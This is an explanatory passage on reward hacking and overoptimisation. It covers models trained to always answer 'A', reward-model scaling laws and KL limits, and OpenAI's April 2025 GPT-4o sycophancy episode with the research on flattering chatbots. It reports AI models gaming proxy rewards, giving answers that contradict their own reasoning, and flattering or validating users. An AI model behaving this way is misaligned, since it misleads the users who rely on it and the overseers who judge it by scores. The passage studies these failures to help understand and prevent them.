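The repairs do not separate perfectly, because a designer could also stop the boat from circling by preventing the lagoon's targets from reappearing, which changes the game but not the scoring rule. The dog's treat would count as a wrong target under Ng's test, since a dog that keeps lifting its paws would keep earning treats, even though the treat is a sensible first step in training. The test is therefore more useful for judging a target that stays in place until the end of training than for judging a temporary reward.

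### Language models that learn the wrong rule

In August 2026, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar published a language-model version of the coin experiment, *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They trained models by reinforcement learning on 1,266 questions whose correct answer was always option A, then tested them on 135 new questions with the answers shuffled. Training rewarded only correct answers, but a model could earn the same reward by always choosing A.

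The small model Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time on the shuffled test and scored about 26%, roughly the same as guessing. It scored about 67% after training on shuffled answers. The larger Qwen models mostly avoided the shortcut, but size alone did not prevent it, since Llama 3.1-8B chose A 94% of the time and scored 31%. The target was sound by Ng's test, because the correct option on a shuffled question earns more than a wrong A.

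Some models still worked out the right answer and then chose a different option. Qwen2.5-3B did this on 66% of test questions according to another AI model that judged its reasoning, but on only 19% according to a simpler check of the last number in its working. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but both figures were far higher than the 6% and zero measured after training on shuffled answers. Like the coin agent, these models kept much of their skill but did not use it for the intended purpose.

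The shortcut also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in areas such as biology and logic, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time on average, compared with 27% after training on shuffled answers. In another test, which used a single prompt, it chose a harmful option over honest work in 84% of samples when the harmful option was A, and never when it was B. This suggests that the model was following the letter and had no preference for harm.

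Mishra and colleagues tried the fix this diagnosis suggests, training the affected models for 200 more steps on questions with shuffled answers. Several recovered almost completely on mathematics. But on questions from other subjects, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time, no less often than before. Correcting the training data was the right kind of repair, but a developer who tested the models only on mathematics could have missed the remaining bias toward A.

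In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) showed how training on one set of tasks can ruin performance on another. They taught a small model, Gemma 3 1B, to answer as one of two characters. "Alice" answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, while "Bob" does the reverse. The questions under the two labels were identical, and at first the model chose each character about half the time.

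The researchers then rewarded correct answers to A questions only. The model began to answer almost always as Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions. Training on B questions had the opposite effect.

A simplified model shows why. Let w_i be the probability of choosing character i, r_i the character's average reward on the training questions, and r̄ the average over all characters, weighted by these probabilities. Each w_i depends on an adjustable score η_i, and is proportional to e^(η_i). Training by gradient ascent changes the scores at the rate

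dη_i/dt = w_i (r_i − r̄).

Training makes characters with above-average rewards more likely, and only their behaviour on the training questions determines those rewards. If two characters tie for the highest reward, the one that is already more likely gains probability faster, so its lead grows. This suggests an explanation for CoinRun, where running right and fetching the coin earned equal rewards. If running right was easier to learn and became common early, training could have strengthened it further without the reward ever favouring it over fetching the coin.

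Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately built the refusals into their model, so the result shows that such a failure can happen but doesn't measure how often it does. They found the same pattern in other models, including one with 27 billion parameters. In another version, training on tasks dated 2025 improved performance on those tasks but left the model underperforming on tasks dated 2026 and 2027. A developer who kept retraining the model on the latest tasks would fix each year's failures only after they had appeared.

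One proposed safeguard is to use process reward models, which score each step of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the evidence for them comes mainly from mathematics and does not show that they can detect an agent pursuing the wrong objective over a long task. For example, checking only the calculations of the models that worked out the right answer and then chose A would have found nothing wrong.

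## Language models trained against a learned reward, and the effect of optimising harder

No program can calculate how helpful a chatbot's answer is, so developers ask people to compare answers and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The score is always a somewhat inaccurate measure of helpfulness, and developers can choose how hard to optimise it, so researchers can measure how helpfulness changes with harder optimisation. In many experiments, the answers improve at first and then get worse, while the reward model's score keeps rising.

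### From human comparisons to a higher-scoring model

Developers usually start with a language model that they have already trained to imitate good answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and people say which of two they prefer. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer y and outputs a single number, r(y). Developers commonly assume that the probability of a person preferring y to another answer y′ is

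P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−[r(y) − r(y′)])).

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

Optimisation depends only on differences between scores. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that a proxy that is wrong by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising it harder cannot make them worse. An error matters when it changes which answers score highest.

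The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling. The language model generates n answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The language model does not change, but every reply takes n times as much computation to produce.

Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model in training, called the policy, writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores them. An algorithm then makes the high-scoring answers more probable, and the updated policy answers the next batch. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much the policy changes in each update. Developers often also subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from the original model.

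### Measuring how far optimisation has gone

The usual measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each answer, take the probability that the optimised model π gives it, divide by the probability that the original model π₀ gives it, and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over the answers that the optimised model writes:

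KL = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The KL divergence is zero if the two models behave identically. It is measured in nats when calculated with natural logarithms. Suppose the optimised model writes only answers from the original model's top 1%, in the same proportions as before. Each of those answers is now 100 times as likely, so the KL divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n sampling, a short calculation gives the exact value. Rank all possible answers by score from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and assume there are no ties. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has a rank with density n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is therefore the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) over that density. Since the average of log u is −1/n,

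KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Best-of-10 has a KL divergence of 1.4 nats and best-of-1,000 has 5.9. The divergence grows slowly with n, so best-of-n is practical only for mild optimisation. In a post on the mathematics of the method, OpenAI reported that on tasks such as summarisation, reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Reaching 10 nats with best-of-n would take about 60,000 answers per prompt.

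### An experiment with a model in place of people

Measuring the whole curve would take a very large number of human judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this by using a fixed "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and kept 10% for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised language models against the proxies, and scored the results with both the proxy and gold models.

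The gold score first rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, and scores measured from the original model's average, two formulas fitted the gold score well:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd);
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the method, the reward model and its training data. Broadly, α describes the initial gain in score and β describes the effect that brings it back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, with a score of α²/4β. (One caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/2β as the maximum score.) The reinforcement learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1).

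Gao and colleagues chose these formulas by trying out several rather than deriving them from theory, and the second cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula, which they chose using data up to n = 1,000, then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training reward models on more comparisons also helped, although those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than guessing. Policy size made little difference. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Pan and colleagues, by contrast, found that larger agents sometimes exploited a wrong reward that smaller ones did not. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they warn that models able to manipulate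 the reward model deliberately might not follow their curves.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare different methods. When the researchers plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

### A worked example, and what it means for diagnosis

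Suppose that α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, and that the proxy score simply equals d. (In the experiments, the proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, but not exactly.)

| Answers sampled (n) | KL divergence | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 147 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 9 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
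| about 24 million | 16 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The gold score peaks at about 147 sampled answers. By 24 million, it has fallen back to where it started, even though the proxy score has kept rising. A developer who samples 6 answers gets the same gold score as one who samples 22,000, but sampling more would raise the score in the first case and lower it in the second.

More optimisation repairs an execution error but eventually worsens a target error of this kind, so developers can learn about a target by varying the optimisation pressure and measuring the goal separately. If the goal falls while the proxy rises, the target is wrong. If both fall, the training itself is more likely to be the problem, for example because it has become unstable. If both rise, developers learn little about the target, since the step from 6 answers to 147 would look the same with a perfect reward model. The textbook *Deep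 Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends checking the final system with human judgements that were not used in training.

Ng's test also applies to an example from Gao and colleagues, who used the prompt "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The answer a small proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", and the one it scored highest out of 100 was a description of a tornado. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90 between the two, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Because the proxy scores the worse answer higher, a better search would still not select "A sponge".

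### When the decline comes

Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the decline in gold score to extremal Goodhart. As optimisation continues, the policy writes answers unlike those in the training comparisons, and the reward model's scores become unreliable. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for example, the reward model may give high scores to answers that are far too long. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls this drop in accuracy, between the training comparisons and the optimised policy's answers, the reward-model generalisation gap. Gao and colleagues point out that random noise in the reward model is not enough to cause the decline, because under regressional Goodhart with normally distributed errors, the gold score falls short of the proxy score but keeps rising with it.

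*AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells an extreme case from OpenAI, in which Paul Christiano's team accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment. The model steered its text towards a wedding party, whatever the prompt. Christiano explained that a weak predictor of sentiment was probably much more confident about weddings than about other happy events.

The effect of optimising harder also depends on the tail of the discrepancy between target and goal. A tail is light if extreme values become rare very quickly, as in a normal distribution, and heavy if they remain fairly common.

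El-Mhamdi and Hoang work out how selective one can safely be. Let ρ be the correlation between target and goal over all options, and let ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), the spread of the discrepancy between them relative to the spread of the goal. Their rule of thumb is that selecting a smaller fraction than ε can be counterproductive if the discrepancy has a heavy enough tail. The limit is the top 48% at a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% at 0.99. Selecting the top 1%, which is roughly what best-of-100 does, would require a correlation of 0.99995. The limit is far looser with normal distributions. At a correlation of 0.99, the target then remains informative until one selects about the top one in 50 billion, and the expected goal keeps rising even beyond that point.

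*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* classifies the possible outcomes mainly by what happens to the expected goal as the target rises.

| Outcome | Correlation among the highest scores | Expected value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Approaches its maximum |
| Benign | Falls to zero | Approaches its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below its maximum |
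| Strong | Not part of the definition | Approaches its minimum |

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's earlier paper used "weak" for a correlation near zero and "strong" for a negative one, so the same word can mean different things in the two papers.

When the discrepancy depends on the goal, the outcome is still benign if both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the discrepancy. But in one heavy-tailed example, large discrepancies occur mostly where the goal is low, and the expected goal falls towards zero as the target rises. In that example, the expected goal falls faster when the tail is lighter, so a lighter tail is not always safer.

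These results allow several shapes of curve. Whether the true reward rises and then falls must depend on the kind of error, as the example of the constant shows, although *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this pattern inevitable for a broad class of methods that includes best-of-n. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists three other possibilities: the true reward may rise throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

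### Limits on KL divergence and early stopping

A penalty on KL divergence is meant to keep the policy close to answers that the reward model can judge. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one answer in a million from the original model earns a mistaken reward of 1,000. A policy that gives such answers 1% of the time raises its average reward by about 10 points, although its answers are no better. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.08 nats, because it behaves as before the other 99% of the time.

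Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of the goal, loosening the KL penalty makes the true value of the answers grow without limit. The scores from two open reward models they examined looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high rewards. Using the highest-scoring string 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

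If those reward models are typical, heavy tails probably don't cause the declines in practice. A more likely cause is a failure of the independence assumption, which Kwa and colleagues think real reward models violate. The assumption fails whenever optimisation leads the policy to answers that the reward model systematically overrates. Gao and colleagues also explain the declines this way.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account of the decline in small environments. They represent each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A reward function corresponds to a direction, and a policy earns more reward the further its point lies in that direction.

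Training moves the point in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90° from the true reward's direction, the true reward rises too. But when the point reaches a face of the solid, it can only move along that face, and moving along it to raise the proxy further may lower the true reward.

This picture gives a rule for when to stop optimising. Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ. If the policy moves at an angle φ to the proxy, it moves at an angle of at most φ + θ to the true reward, so the true reward is certain to rise as long as φ + θ is below 90°. The proxy reward gained per unit of distance is proportional to cos φ, so the developer should stop when this rate falls below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30°, that means stopping when the rate falls below half its maximum.

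Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in grid worlds, randomly generated environments and branching trees. Without it, the true reward fell at some point in 19.3% of experiments. This figure depends on their proxies, which they made by mixing the true reward with a random one, so it doesn't show how often real rewards fail. The rule prevented every fall, but on average it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. This reward is lost because the rule stops optimisation as soon as any possible true reward within the angle θ might fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule also gives no protection if the developer underestimates θ.

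For language models, a developer can limit the KL divergence instead. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping, making the gold score level off sooner. At any given KL divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, which widened the gap between them. They caution that this result may depend heavily on their training settings. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* proposes HedgeTune, an algorithm that looks for the best setting for best-of-n and similar methods, so that the system relies less on very high proxy scores.

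### How far a gold model can stand in for people

The gold model is itself learned and has its own faults. For the riddle about holes and water, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and "A sponge" 0.48, though most people would surely prefer the sponge. The proxies have the same basic architecture as the gold model, so they may share some of its mistakes. The gold score cannot show a mistake that both models make, so answers could get worse for people before the gold score falls.

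Gao and colleagues note a more basic limitation, which is that their experiment leaves out the ways human choices can differ from what people really want. People may, for instance, choose an answer that only looks correct. Even a reward model that predicted every choice perfectly would have this problem. This matters for cases such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, where user approval was used as a reward.

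Freitag and colleagues selected translations with COMET-QE, which was in effect best-of-1,000 sampling against a learned score. Professional translators rated the selected translations below beam search output. This shows that a learned score can mislead by human standards as well as by another model's, but the comparison doesn't show how quality changes with harder optimisation or where it peaks.

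### Reward-model errors that come from limited data

In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the gold model defined the goal and supplied every label, so the labels matched the goal. The proxies went wrong because they were small, were trained on too few comparisons, or had to score answers unlike those in their training data. One could therefore object that the experiment is evidence about execution error but not about wrong targets.

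The objection is right that the reward model's error is one of execution, but that error becomes a target error for the policy, much as a translation model's training errors become a bad target for decoding. Developers can still use the distinction to decide what to repair. Collecting more comparisons or using a larger reward model will help, whereas training the policy for longer will eventually do harm.

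Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured how much more data helps. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In their theory, the greatest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. When K is small, the gain grows with the square root of K, as in earlier work. Once K passes log M, the data run out of information about which answers are better, and further optimisation can only exploit errors. The safe KL limit therefore grows with the logarithm of the data, and ten times as many comparisons justify at most about 2.3 extra nats.

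The gain grows slowly as comparisons are added. If it were exactly proportional to √log M, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would increase it by only 40%, and doubling it would take about 130 billion comparisons. The experimental results fit the formula closely, even when the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the preferences. But a formula with log M in place of its square root fitted almost as well, and slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. Aouad and colleagues optimised by best-of-n and by an idealised form of reinforcement learning, and have not yet tested their formula with human preferences or by actually training a policy.

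Developers can also pause training from time to time, ask people to compare the current policy's answers, and train a new reward model on the results. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k such rounds would add βd·log k to the final gold score, if α and β stayed the same and the distances added up. Each doubling of the number of rounds would then add the same amount. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* likewise reports that retraining on fresh feedback slows the decline, but that each round brings a smaller benefit.

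### Newer training methods and reward models

Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons, making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that DPO and related methods follow the same curve as reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), with GPT-4's judgements used in place of the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not prevent the decline in measured quality, and may have made it worse.

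Some newer reward models write a judgement in words instead of producing a number. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained such judges to choose the better of two short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning first, while others gave only the answer. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with an online form of DPO, in which the judge compares new stories from the current policy. A 32-billion-parameter gold model, trained on Reddit votes, rated the policies on an Elo scale, which calculates ratings from wins and losses as in chess.

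The reasoning judges were more accurate than the answer-only judges on a fixed set of story pairs at every size tested, but the answer-only judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. With judges and policies of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained by the answer-only judge peaked at 961 Elo. The policy trained by the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose reasoning judge had no special training in judging stories.

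Some reasoning judges from partway through training also produced better policies than later, more accurate versions did. A judge's accuracy on a fixed test is therefore a proxy for its value as a reward, and developers can over-optimise it. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy.

Reasoning may not be the cause of the difference in this comparison, because the two kinds of judge also differed in their training. The gold model agreed with the Reddit votes on only 79% of held-out pairs. A smaller follow-up with another learned judge was inconclusive.

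Known correct answers, where they exist, are a firmer check than a gold model. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning on a proxy reward. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while the number of correct answers on 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. On a separate set of 320 questions, the full training run turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and only 4 wrong answers into correct ones. The model's answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

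## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and the use of user approval as a reward

Researchers can use a gold model or known answers to find errors in a learned reward. A problem is harder to notice when the reward correctly predicts people's approval but the approval itself is misplaced. OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot became sycophantic. Sycophancy is when a model agrees with, flatters or validates its users even when criticism or independent judgement would be more useful to them.

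OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published on 2 May, says the company monitored early use for two days and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the updated model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an OpenAI post from earlier that week.

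### What the update changed

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores its chat models' answers with several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave. The target is a weighted combination of these signals, so changing the weights alone changes the target.

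The April update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings users give ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". OpenAI also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

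Some made-up numbers show how two harmless changes can combine into a harmful one. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 6 points and a flattering answer 4, while user approval gives them 3 and 8. If the primary signal has weight w and approval has the remaining 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 6w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 3w

flattering: 4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w.

The candid answer scores higher if w is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Lowering w from 0.9 to 0.8 leaves it ahead, 5.4 to 4.8, but lowering w again to 0.7 puts the flattering answer ahead, 5.2 to 5.1. A developer who tested each 0.1 reduction separately, starting from 0.9, would have found nothing wrong.

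It isn't clear how new the use of ratings was. In its first post, OpenAI said it already used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to teach its models, but in the second it described an additional reward introduced with this update. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in his note on the second post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that he was surprised this seemed to be the first such use, since OpenAI had been collecting the ratings for a couple of years.

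Thumbs ratings also differ from the comparisons that usually train a reward model because the person who asked the question also rates the answer. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, quotes John Schulman, who co-authored the overoptimisation study with gold models, as saying that sycophancy probably results when the same person does both. For example, a user who describes a quarrel with their sister has a stake in the answer that a paid rater does not.

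### The evaluations before release

OpenAI tested the update in several ways before releasing it, including an A/B test, which gives a small number of users the new version and compares the results with those of the existing version.

| Evaluation | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm by malicious users, plus answers on topics such as suicide and health | No problem reported |
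| Expert testing | How the model felt in conversation | Some testers felt it was slightly off |
| A/B test | Thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |
| Sycophancy test | Not part of the release process | None |

OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but had not yet turned that research into release tests. It therefore had to decide whether to trust its good metrics or the impressions of a few expert testers. It trusted the metrics, and later called this the wrong decision. Willison considers this the biggest mistake of the episode. Lambert is more sympathetic, arguing that AI researchers work by improving measurable scores and would find it risky to hold back a model on a hunch.

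A New York Times investigation suggests that the testers' objections were more specific than OpenAI's account implies. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of the article, cites four employees who said users preferred the version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off, and according to three employees it created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but also that it had discussed the risk for some time. Both accounts can be accurate if the discussion took place outside formal testing, but that would mean OpenAI had identified the problem without having a test for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly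 return rates had become the key measures of ChatGPT's success.

### Why the A/B test could not expose the problem

The A/B test measured much the same thing that the new reward had trained the model to increase. Users were likely to give higher ratings whether the model had become more useful or had learned to flatter them, so OpenAI could not tell from a good result which had happened. The test could have detected an execution error, such as a model that had trained on ratings but still annoyed people.

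Return visits record what people do instead of what they say, but they may not be an independent check on ratings, because people may also come back for the flattery. Lambert wonders whether the new model might have been a better assistant for most purposes and bad only for personal reflection and debate. If so, good ratings for recipes and spreadsheets could have raised the average and hidden the harm to people who wanted advice about their marriage.

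Asking users directly about sycophancy might have helped. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated chatbots for sycophancy, and the highly sycophantic chatbots scored 2.32 standard deviations above the less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. However, the chatbots were deliberately made to differ, and people who are busy with a task may not notice sycophancy. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) reports that novices working on a technical problem were largely unaware of how sycophancy affected a chatbot's answers. One blamed their poor performance with the more sycophantic chatbot on their own uninformed questions.

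### Experiments on approval and judgement

Several research teams have since measured how people rate agreeable answers and how those answers affect them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or did not. In the third, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic answer, in points on a seven-point scale.

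| Outcome | Imagined dispute, first experiment | Imagined dispute, second experiment | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the answer | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of asking again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

An A/B test would have recorded only the outcomes in the last two rows, and both favour the sycophantic model. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who received the non-sycophantic answer apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of the others.

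According to the study's 2025 preprint, however, the researchers instructed the non-sycophantic chatbot in the live chat to treat people's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The experiment therefore compared approval with disapproval, and some of the effect may come from the disapproval. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, so a participant who came away more confident had not necessarily been misled.

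In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a neutral chatbot for comparison and found smaller effects. In a three-week trial with 1,364 people, those who talked to a sycophantic chatbot ended up slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions than those who talked to the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations). They did not spend less time with other people or become less intellectually humble. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice.

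*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, a preprint by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports similar results for political conversations. In three experiments with 3,285 people, participants preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones and regarded the sycophantic ones as unbiased, but their own views became more extreme and more certain. The change in views came from the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, while validation made the conversations enjoyable. If so, a developer could remove the flattering language and still leave much of the harm.

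The largest test of decisions, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), reports contrary evidence. Its 1,500 participants each received ten tasks from a set of thirty, such as dividing money or forecasting the stock market. They first said which way they were leaning, and some then consulted a chatbot before deciding. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the person's leaning. Yet it narrowed the gap between people with opposite leanings by 0.22 standard deviations and improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations in tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed about these tasks, 82.3% had predicted that the gap would widen.

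When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, the benefit shrank, but decisions were still no more polarised than without a chatbot. Participants also found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. More flattery therefore does not always increase approval, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy people like best.

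Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared an ordinary chatbot with an "objective" version, instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and with two sycophantic versions. In one experiment 200 people discussed policy questions, and in another 198 got feedback on emails they had written. People rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. Which version people used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or to the quality of their emails.

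Together with Conlon and Schwardmann's results, this suggests that users penalise unusual candour in their ratings more reliably than they reward extra flattery. If so, a developer who trained on approval would have trouble making an already sycophantic model more candid, even if the ratings never pushed it to extreme sycophancy. The clearest harm appears in personal disputes and political arguments, where people want to be right. Most of these studies asked people about their beliefs and intentions instead of observing what they later did.

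### Wrong signal or wrong weight

OpenAI's two posts suggest different diagnoses. In the first, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", which makes short-term approval look like the wrong target. In the second, it said ratings were often useful and blamed the combined changes for weakening the primary signal, which makes the mixture of reward signals look sound in principle but badly weighted. Either way, the target was wrong, because the target was the whole mixture, which presumably scored flattering answers above candid ones. The diagnoses differ on whether to remove the approval signal or reduce its weight.

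Lambert adds a third possibility. He thinks OpenAI probably trained a reward model to predict the ratings, and that GPT-4o over-optimised against it. This over-optimisation would eventually lower real approval, but users in OpenAI's A/B test seemed to like the model. Errors in a reward model may have contributed, but they cannot explain why users liked GPT-4o.

Some evidence suggests that the problem went beyond one badly chosen weight. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from several companies on posts in which Reddit users had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases on average. The models included a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), another reprint of the New York Times article, reports that OpenAI's leaders received a wave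 of emails in March 2025 from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The primary signal had therefore only partly limited sycophancy before the update.

OpenAI's primary reward signal may also favor sycophancy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that agreement with a user's views is one of the best predictors of which answer people prefer in comparison data. If the primary signal relied on such comparisons, giving it more weight would reduce sycophancy but not eliminate it.

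The safe weight for approval depends on how well the other signals detect flattery. In the made-up example, approval could have up to 2/7 (about 29%) of the weight before the flattering answer won. If the primary signal had scored the flattering answer 5.9 instead of 4, the limit would have been about 2%. A weight that works for coding questions could therefore be far too high for personal advice, where flattery is harder to detect.

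OpenAI could test which reading is right by training several versions of the model that differ only in the weight on approval, including one with no weight, and judging them by something other than approval. Experts could rate the candour of the answers, or people could report weeks later how the advice had turned out. If a moderate weight gave better results than none, the signal was useful and OpenAI had given it too much influence. If every weight made the results worse, approval was the wrong thing to reward. OpenAI would also need versions without the memory and data changes, since it suspects these contributed. Neither post gives the weights, the A/B test figures or any results from such a comparison.

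Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may also deserve separate treatment. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Lambert agrees that people click it out of frustration, but he wonders who regularly clicks thumbs-up. A developer could use thumbs-down ratings to find bad answers without training the model to earn thumbs-up ratings.

### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI said that problems with a model's behaviour would in future be able to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B results looked good. This addresses the April decision most directly. The company also promised to:

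- add sycophancy tests to its release process;
- give more weight to hands-on testing;
- let volunteers try some updates before release;
- announce even small updates, along with their known limitations.

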